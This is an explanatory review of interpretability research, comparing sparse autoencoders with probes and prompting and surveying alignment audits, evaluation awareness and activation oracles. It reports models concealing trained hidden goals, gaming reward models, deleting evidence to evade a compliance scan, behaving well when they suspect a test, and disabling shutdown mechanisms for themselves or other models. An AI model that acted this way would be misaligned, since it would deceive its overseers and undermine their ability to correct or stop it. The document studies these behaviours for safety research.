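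The dictionaries did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. Early in the project, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The dense probe also benefited from the cleaning, so the published scores understate what the dictionaries contributed.

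Smith and colleagues could not say why the sparse probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even an ideal dictionary would work poorly. The dictionary may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. It may also have learned latents for misleading patterns as readily as for meaningful ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents did not favour the meaningful ones.

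### A hundred more classification tasks

A single task could be a poor match for sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their experiments also used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

They imagined a researcher who trains several kinds of classifier, picks whichever does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They asked whether this researcher would do better with sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes among the options, because with enough attempts some SAE probes would win by luck. With plenty of training data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly.

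The team expected this and went on to test harder conditions, cutting the training examples to as few as two, making one answer much rarer than the other, and randomly flipping some training labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of them. The result with few examples is especially relevant to safety, because a company may have seen only a handful of cases of the behaviour it wants to detect. It also weakens the case Templeton and colleagues made for dictionaries in 2024, when latents beat probe directions built from a few examples, although that comparison was mostly about steering.

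SAE probes also often did worse on data that differed from the training set. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a latent whose label mentioned living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, and its label, though accurate for English, did not mention this limitation.

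In 2024, Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset about the misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was weak. In their own experiments, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text, but the baselines still read only the last token, the SAE probes won on 19.6%. Once the baselines could also use the whole text, the SAE probes won on 8.7%.

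The search for errors in datasets went similarly. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent often conflicted with the labels. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority judgment differed from the label in 25% of cases. A plain probe flagged many of the same mistakes, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because the latent had not learned from the faulty labels. Having many separate latents can also reveal several flaws at once, whereas a single probe may reveal only the most obvious one.

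### Steering and the quality of labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detecting concepts and steering with them, using 500 concepts at each of four places across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts were automated labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. The competing methods had 144 training examples per concept.

The simplest of these methods is the difference in means. It resembles the cat direction in the first section, except that researchers also subtract the average activations on text without the concept.

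A language model scored steering by giving each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives zero. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the steered model produce incoherent text about the concept.

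| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the SAE's poor detection score came from its labels. When Wu and colleagues chose the best latent using the examples instead of the labels, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledged that the automated labels often described individual words and missed more abstract concepts. The improved score was still barely higher than that of a classifier that counts words, and choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

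Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering models, so the direction that best detects a concept need not be the one the model uses to produce it. Prompting beat every method that edits activations, which is less surprising because developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting would be less useful for suppressing a hidden behaviour.

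Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that this test had been unfair to sparse autoencoders. They labelled latents with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. They then kept the best-matching pairs of tag and latent and tuned the steering strength for each. With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering came close to the scores AxBench had reported for LoRA, but it still fell short of prompting.

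The rebuttal is convincing about the labels, but it does not reverse the ranking. The new study tested concepts already shown to match the dictionary well, while the LoRA scores came from AxBench's own list of concepts. A safety team usually starts with a concept and cannot swap it for one with a better latent. The method also needs labelled data, which removes part of the advantage of learning a dictionary without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and recommend it for research more than for products.

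Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, answered with a song and a long commentary on its lyrics, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026). He objects partly to cost, estimating that the computing power used to train Gemma Scope would cost at least $200,000. He argues that thousands or even millions of small supervised classifiers can be cheaper than one large dictionary. Classifiers compare less favourably when many teams share a free dictionary, as they do with Gemma Scope.

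### Whether readable latents are more useful

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models to test whether the most readable ones were also the best at steering. If so, researchers could improve one quality by working on the other. The team measured readability with an automated label score and usefulness with AxBench's steering score.

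The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the dictionaries' readability and their steering performance was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that the more readable of two dictionaries picked at random would be better at steering about 65% of the time. The researchers then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering scores by about half compared with the best earlier selection method, but their correlation with readability fell to roughly zero.

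Automated readability scores have known flaws, including that they are often high for latents that respond to a single word, so a better measure might show a stronger link between readability and control performance. For now, though, a team cannot assume that a dictionary with sensible-looking labels will also work well for control.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer might want to remove a model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons without making it worse at anything else. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tests this on two small Gemma models, using biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

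Some individual latents worked well. Suppressing a biology latent could make a model fail some biology questions with little effect on other subjects. But setting the latent to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to make its value negative. Anthropic's work on attribution graphs required similarly strong interventions.

Farrell and colleagues had to suppress several latents at once to remove several topics, which caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. They concluded that either the dictionaries or the intervention method would have to improve before the approach could compete.

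### The features behind emergent misalignment

Sparse autoencoders have done better at explaining unexpected model behavior. In 2025 researchers found that training a model to do one narrow thing badly, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which they call emergent misalignment. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

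Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations and ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour.

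Several of the ten seemed to represent bad characters, and the most powerful was a "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the behaviour. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. The latent also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study, and it sometimes signalled a problem before tests of the models' answers did.

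This result is closer to what the optimists hoped for than any of the classification results. The training data was about code or cars, so the researchers had no obvious reason to build a probe for villainous characters. They got that hypothesis from the dictionary, and steering in both directions supported it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues later found similar latents in four open models. Steering with single latents made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

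The work at OpenAI does not show that a dictionary was needed to find the explanation. The researchers already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that brought it out. The written reasoning of some misaligned reasoning models contained references to a "bad boy persona", so a careful reader might have guessed part of the explanation. The difference between the two models' average activations might also have given a usable steering vector, though without a label to explain it. Repairing the model did not require interpretability, since training on a few hundred harmless examples restored its behaviour.

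### What DeepMind decided

The DeepMind team published its results in March 2025, three months before the OpenAI study. It said it would give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the moment, but would keep them as one of its tools. It planned to compare models before and after training, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason in writing.

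Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were not useless and that they could imagine returning to SAE research if its main problems became more tractable. They were particularly hopeful about using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures, as OpenAI later did. They did not advise everyone else to give up on SAEs, but they encouraged researchers to find out why dictionaries fail at practical tasks instead of making small improvements to the balance between sparsity and reconstruction.

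The post's most pessimistic claims were predictions. The team thought that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform the field soon and plausibly never would. It also speculated that the field had put somewhat too much effort into them. The team did not change its overall strategy until December, a change Nanda discussed in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

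Many people took the post as a stronger verdict than it was. Potts had complained in August 2024 that the field was converging on SAEs without a record of success. In *Methodological disaster zone*, he says that most negative evaluations carried little weight until influential insiders became critical. He thinks opinion then swung too far the other way, as if people had learned that jigsaws are useful only for cutting curves and decided that carpentry was useless.

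### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

The announcement started a public exchange on X among Nanda, Marks of Anthropic, Tom McGrath of Goodfire, and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, who co-authored both the post and the unlearning study. Marks copied the exchange into the comments under the post.

McGrath first defended methods that learn without labels, which he considered the only way to learn anything new from a model. Nanda replied that finding unexpected things was still a promising use of SAEs, but that people had hoped for much more, including a complete and crisp decomposition of a model into concepts. He thought such a decomposition should have done better on the unfamiliar prompts.

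Marks disagreed. He thought sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if an SAE perfectly decomposed activations into understandable latents. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

The formula for a dictionary shows why he could be right. If the dictionary is perfect, the activation is exactly *x* = *c* + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ, and a dense probe with weights *w* computes

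w · x = w · c + Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

The dense probe therefore already uses every latent, giving latent *i* a weight of w · dᵢ. Restricting a probe to 20 latents helps only if the other latents are mostly irrelevant. If people's idea of harmful intent depends a little on each of 200 concepts, the restriction discards useful information, however good the dictionary is.

A perfect dictionary could still have some advantage. In the three-neuron example, the directions for cats, tax law and French text are at right angles to one another and fill the space, while the invoices direction overlaps with two of them. No dense probe can respond to invoices without also responding to at least one of the other three, but a probe on the invoices latent can. This matters less in a real model, where thousands of dimensions leave more room between directions.

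However, Marks's argument does not explain why probes on reconstructed activations did worse than ordinary probes. Their AUROC was 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts. A perfect dictionary would reproduce each activation exactly and leave no gap, so the loss comes from the dictionary's errors. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ideal SAEs could do, but much stronger evidence that existing SAEs lose relevant information.

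Marks also proposed a test he considered fairer, in which people read the latents' labels and decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model to rank the latents by relevance. Dropping the less relevant latents raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but these gains were small compared with how far the probes' AUROC had fallen when they moved to that data.

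### Should a strong baseline count against interpretability as a whole?

Marks also argued that if a method that has nothing to do with interpretability beats an SAE, researchers should conclude that interpretability in general is less needed than they thought, not just that SAEs are a poor version of it. He counted a linear probe as such a method when people use it only as a classifier and don't study the direction it finds. Conmy agreed with most of this. He said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly and had moved towards evaluations and other work on model internals.

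By this standard, DeepMind's result counts against mechanistic interpretability, because the winning probe doesn't explain how the model works. The result still shows that looking inside models is useful. A company that wants a monitor with a measured error rate can use the probe, and Smith and colleagues recommended such probes as monitors that take little compute. AxBench supports Marks's conclusion more directly, since prompting beat every method of steering through the activations and requires no access to them.

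The conclusion is harder to extend to problems nobody has described, where dictionaries should have their main advantage. Tests on known concepts also tend to favour probes, because researchers can usually train a probe on some of the examples they need for scoring. Another commenter under the DeepMind post accepted that simple methods can answer many questions about current models' behaviour, but thought this might not last as models change.

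Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He thought most of that value lay in cases where no data can separate two explanations of a model's behaviour. For example, a model might give the answer it believes, or the answer it thinks the person checking it believes. Both explanations predict the same answer whenever the checker is right, so reliably labelled examples cannot distinguish them, but examining the model's internal mechanism might.

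Marks's main demonstration used a classifier that relied on gender to sort people's biographies. He and his colleagues removed this reliance by finding and disabling the relevant latents, without any labelled data about gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks conceded that this made him less confident that the technique would succeed on harder problems. Another participant doubted that the situation would arise often in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

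### How much the failures add up to

Nanda told Marks that the probing experiment was only one factor in his change of mind. Several other attempts at practical tasks had failed, the dictionaries had problems such as absorption and missing features, and most of the successes seemed niche or involved discovery. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. His team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved.

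Weak results can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose each failure is twice as likely if SAEs are modestly useful as if they are transformative. Starting from even odds, one failure makes "modestly useful" twice as likely as "transformative", and four independent failures make it 16 times as likely.

But these failures were not fully independent. DeepMind's experiment, AxBench and most of the work by Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope dictionaries, so a weakness in those dictionaries could have affected all three. Some of the studies also shared researchers. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind experiment and the Kantamneni study, and Conmy worked on the unlearning study. AxBench, however, came from a separate group at Stanford, and Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a Llama model with a different set of dictionaries.

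Nanda's argument therefore remains a good reason not to expect current SAEs to outperform simpler methods across all tasks. Later work with better labels suggests that AxBench scored SAE steering too low, but SAE steering still performs worse than prompting. The argument applies much less to discovery, which Nanda had exempted, and the emergent misalignment results have since strengthened the case for that exemption.

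A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post suggested a test that would suit sparse autoencoders better: comparing how well latents and probes predict, from part of a prompt, whether the model will refuse to answer. The model may have its own notion of harm, slightly different from the one people used to label the prompts. A latent for the model's notion would match those labels less well than a probe trained on them, but it might better predict what the model will do.

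## Has looking inside models improved real safety checks?

The best remaining case for sparse autoencoders is discovery, where investigators don't yet know what is wrong with a model. In an alignment audit, for example, investigators examine a model, usually before release, for goals or habits its developer did not intend. Audits also test whether interpretability is useful in practice, because one can ask whether the auditors would have reached the same conclusion without evidence from inside the model.

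### The search for a hidden goal

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using the model that recommended chocolate for soup. They first trained it on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, then to exploit some of those flaws, and finally to conceal this goal when questioned. Four teams who knew none of this looked for anything suspicious. The three that could inspect the model's internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

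The team with a sparse autoencoder finished well ahead, but the training data offered another way to find the model's hidden goal. Google DeepMind noted in a footnote that a small fraction of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". Semantic search finds text by meaning, so a query about AI systems that game their graders would return the invented documents even if they used other words. Investigators can do a similar search with a sparse autoencoder by looking up which documents activate a suspicious latent. If a model picked up a goal by accident, its training data would probably contain no documents describing that goal.

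One game with four teams also can't separate the quality of the tools from the skill of the people, and nobody can play again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could start afresh each time, and described them in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first idea, but running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. In one run, the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model.

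Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning, so the internal evidence helped produce the conclusion rather than just confirm it. But Anthropic had also used this model to develop the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

A different agent produced the agent findings that Anthropic published from its real audit of Claude Opus 4. It held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and needed no access to the model's internals. In tests, it found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

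Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) later tested Anthropic's whole auditing procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person and an auditing agent worked together to examine five models. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior, which made this a much easier test than the hidden-goal game. The exercise also measured the audit as a whole, so it is not evidence for any one tool.

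### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the awareness of being tested

The clearest use of internal methods on a commercial model came in September 2025. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to act unethically, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It did not act unethically in any of them. But Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, states that in more than 80% of the scenarios the model's output included a comment that the situation looked like a test. The perfect score might reflect good values, or it might show that the model behaves well when a situation looks like a test.

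Making the test realistic enough to fix this is hard, partly because models can recognise text that another model wrote. The researchers instead tried using steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

They chose 14 directions in activation space that might represent this awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder latents with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second described it as just having a conversation. The researchers subtracted the model's activations at the end of the second prompt from those at the end of the first.

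With three neurons, the first prompt might give (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) and the second (0.5, 0.3, 0.4). The difference, (0, 0.6, −0.2), is the "testing" direction. The researchers subtracted one direction at a time, at every token. Weak steering did nothing and strong steering made the model incoherent, so they adjusted the strength by trial and error and discarded garbled answers.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of scenarios. For most directions, the rate was between 1 and 5% or stayed at zero. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random latents at the same strength. This reduced mentions of testing too, but by less, and it produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

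In one scenario, the model learned that a compliance scan was about to expose its misconduct and that it could delete the files without leaving a record. It normally refused to delete them, but with the "testing" direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness of testing may affect the model's behavior even when its output doesn't mention a test.

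### What the 8% does and does not show

The result is good evidence that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in these scenarios depended on representations related to testing. It does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. The figure is the highest of 14 results, which biases it upwards, and eight cases in 100 would be compatible with an underlying rate of about 4% to 15%. But the figure could also be too low, because steering may have removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested.

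The steering may also have changed something else. A direction could partly represent ethical behaviour as well as testing, so subtracting it could make a well-behaved model behave worse. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought this unlikely. The prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour, but the random latents cannot rule the problem out. The model also deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledged that steering might have impaired its reasoning.

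The effect varied widely between tests. Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. The researchers also studied an earlier version of the model without steering. Among its answers that did not mention testing, the latents' activity predicted which would be misaligned only slightly better than chance.

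The internal evidence changed how Anthropic interpreted the perfect score, but not its overall verdict. The model's own remarks had already raised the suspicion. Steering added causal evidence and a rough idea of how much of the good behaviour was in doubt. Even with the most effective steering, the final model misbehaved no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the 100 scenarios. Anthropic still judged Sonnet 4.5 very likely to be among the most trustworthy systems yet released. It also recommended making audits of models' internals a standard part of pre-release safety evaluations.

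Google DeepMind described the episode more boldly, saying that a safety evaluation broke and interpretability researchers were able to fix it. "Partly fixed" would be more accurate, and DeepMind says elsewhere in the post that steering partially mitigated the problem. Anthropic itself concluded that the results strongly suggested a need for more realistic tests.

### Why two prompts were enough

Google DeepMind reports that the best method in this case was a direction derived from a single pair of prompts, and that sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of investment. The team would have expected autoencoders to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one.

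This is probably because the researchers already knew what they wanted to suppress. If you can describe a concept, you can write two prompts that differ mainly in that concept, and subtracting the model's activations on one from its activations on the other cancels much of what the prompts share. The resulting vector can combine everything the model associates with being tested. A dictionary may split the same idea among latents for fiction, simulations and suspicious content, so suppressing one latent leaves the others in place.

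However, some of the difference could come from steering strength, because the researchers standardised the length of the latent directions but not of the prompt-pair directions. In a second experiment with longer, multi-turn audits, at least two directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, the "Fake or suspicious content" latent and a prompt pair that contrasted fictional and real scenarios.

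Unlike the prompts, the dictionary could reveal changes in the model without anyone naming the relevant latents in advance. Anthropic had compared versions of the model from different points in training and found that four latents, including "Fake or suspicious content", had become more active on the misalignment tests. This suggested that training had strengthened the model's recognition of tests. The steering required very little understanding of how the model worked. DeepMind's team praised it for that reason, and did not count it as mechanistic interpretability.

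### Internal evidence in later system cards

Anthropic has continued to report analyses of model internals in its system cards. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists such analyses alongside behavioural tests, such as one that checks whether the model rates transcripts higher when told that Claude wrote them.

The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also includes evidence from inside the models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note that the Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 cards apply interpretability to questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so, is thinking about its grader, or has negative emotions it does not express. They add that the cards hedge most of these findings because it is hard to know how far to trust them.

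If an interpretability tool indicates that a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested, and no other method can check this, the finding can justify further investigation but is a weak basis for overturning a conclusion. The main reason to trust the tool in such cases is its record on questions with known answers.

### Shutdown resistance without any internal tools

DeepMind's interpretability team settled another safety question without examining activations. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. This could have been a sign of a drive for self-preservation. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how they read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in a similar environment.

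The user told Gemini to keep requesting problems and to submit all the answers at the end. On the third request, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. To obey, Gemini had to request another problem anyway and lose the chance to submit its answers. When the user had said in advance that Gemini must allow a shutdown, it obeyed at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the rest, it took actions such as inspecting the shutdown script or trying to rename it. Its reasoning in those runs always mentioned finishing the task or saving its work.

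The researchers suspected that Gemini could not tell which instruction mattered more. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the same wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini showed no resistance in 500 runs each. In a final control, the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

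After researchers read the model's reasoning and reworded the prompt, the behaviour no longer looked like good evidence of a survival drive. Rewording the prompt gave more convincing evidence than the reasoning alone, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong, as Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic was.

Some disagreement remains about what the experiment ruled out. A commenter argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task already shows the pattern that worries safety researchers, since staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. In the commenter's view, the clearer prompt only outweighed that reasoning, and developers cannot write a special instruction for every harmful shortcut. A respondent answered that the results can be explained by a model protecting its one assigned task, though they do not rule out that it has learned to preserve itself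 in general.

The fix was also less general than the perfect scores might suggest. Palisade's own clarified prompts reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which obedience depended on how clear the instruction was and even on where it appeared in the prompt. Unclear priorities may not explain why models resist the shutdown of other models. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a researcher named Song reported that models had done so even though the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a goal. For example, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had previously worked well with.

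### Turning activations into sentences

Gemini's reasoning was easy to read because it was in English. Several newer methods try to make activations almost as easy to read. One uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that the oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and placeholder positions where researchers insert the activations they want to know about. An auditor can ask, for example, whether the model believes it is being tested, and get an answer in words.

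Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported in *Activation Oracles* that activation oracles matched or exceeded the best earlier interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. Unlike a probe, an oracle does not need new training for every question. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free-form text without needing a question.

An oracle's answer may be fluent but wrong. The oracle might also base its answer only on the words the model was reading, which an auditor could have done without it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests for this second problem by giving the oracle activations from exactly the same words, but with different text before them. If the answers change meaningfully, the oracle must be using information beyond those words. Oracles trained with the paper's improved methods did significantly better on this test.

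Other problems are harder to fix. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in a test on safety tasks were too generic to check. An oracle may also fail to describe something the activations represent, so its failure to report a hidden goal is weak evidence that there is none.

### Fifty-six models with planted secrets

The hidden-goal game involved one model, and a tool might work unusually well on that model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The models differed in how they learned the behaviour and how they learned to hide it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

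With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts and return the responses, without looking inside the target model. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the target continued raw text outside the usual chat format, and to 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models confessed to faults they did not have.

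Internal tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made little difference on models trained with example conversations, and they lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

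Internal tools may have looked so valuable in the original game because its target had also learned from invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues found that such models are the easiest to audit. A model that developed a dangerous goal during ordinary training might be much harder to audit, because the goal could be spread more widely through its internals.

Some useful individual results don't show in the averages. When a model was biased against AI regulation, the agent discovered the bias in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. Latents about AI governance led it to ask about specific policies, so the internal evidence changed its conclusion in those runs. But an activation oracle raised the total to 14, and two of the prompting tools raised it to 15. No internal tool helped with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, but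 having the model write the user's messages exposed the bias in nearly every run.

Better evidence did not always improve the agent's answers. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder pointed to latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might have made the connection. These results therefore measure how useful the tools were to a fairly weak investigator, and may understate how much information the tools provide.

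### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Tests that use planted behaviours are also open to doubt, because narrow training can leave unusually visible traces. If a model has been trained to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether internal tools would help explain odd behaviour that nobody had trained into the model. Marks, who had led the hidden-goal study, supervised the work.

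In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". The function could return numbers larger than "max", but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors.

The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would shift how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers got the correct answers by changing the prompts and measuring the effect.

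None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same overall result. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but the predictions still did not improve.

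The tools changed some answers, but the improvements were offset by cases where their outputs missed the relevant information or misled Opus. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. Among the claims where the change mattered, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6%. Knowing that Gemma represents "max" and a range doesn't show that one caused the mistake about the other.

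Barez and colleagues cite this study in their survey, which finds no clear gains for auditing agents from current mechanistic tools. That fairly summarizes the average results, but the study covered only tools that read activations, a narrower set than "current mechanistic tools" suggests. The researchers excluded steering and other interventions because these would come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. They also did not test attribution graphs, which might have traced the link from the input names to the wrong range.

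Karvonen and colleagues tested another possible defence of these tools, that their purpose is to suggest explanations rather than choose between them. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely, and described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without giving the cause. In every case, the explanation credited to the tool was among Claude's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

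This weakens the claim that the tool was needed, but Opus 4.5 may have learned one of the four explanations in training. Anthropic had already published the finding that models plan rhymes in advance in March 2025, and Opus 4.5 made that explanation its first guess in seven of ten attempts. Explanations also often seem easier to guess once someone has found the behaviour and described it clearly. An auditor searching for an unknown goal does not have that description, and for that task the evidence for internal tools still comes mostly from models with planted secrets.

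## Can an incomplete explanation support a guarantee?

A search that finds no hidden goal is weak evidence of safety unless the tools would probably have found one if it existed. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports no deception circuit, when there could be one in the other 70%.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its model contains a dangerous mechanism. Suppose also that such a mechanism would sit in one place, that every place is equally likely, and that the team would recognise it on sight. Out of 1,000 models like this, 100 would be dangerous. The team would catch 30 of them and find nothing in the other 970 models, 70 of which would be dangerous. A clean search therefore lowers the risk only from 10% to 7.2%. In general,

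risk after a clean search = p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq)

Here p is the risk beforehand, and q is the chance that the search would have found a dangerous mechanism if one existed. Coverage alone doesn't determine q. The team might examine the parts that contribute most to the model's answers about itself, where a mechanism for deception is more likely to be. On the other hand, current tools are best at finding common features, so a mechanism with a rare trigger may well be in the part they leave out. The same 30% coverage can therefore justify very different conclusions:

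| Chance that the mechanism is in the examined 30% | Chance that the team would recognise it there | Risk after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (equally likely anywhere) | 100% | 7.2% |
| 80% | 100% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 100% | 9.5% |

Reducing the risk from 10% to 0.1% would require a q of about 99.1%. A company can estimate q by planting mechanisms in test models and counting how many the team finds, as AuditBench did. However, planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own.

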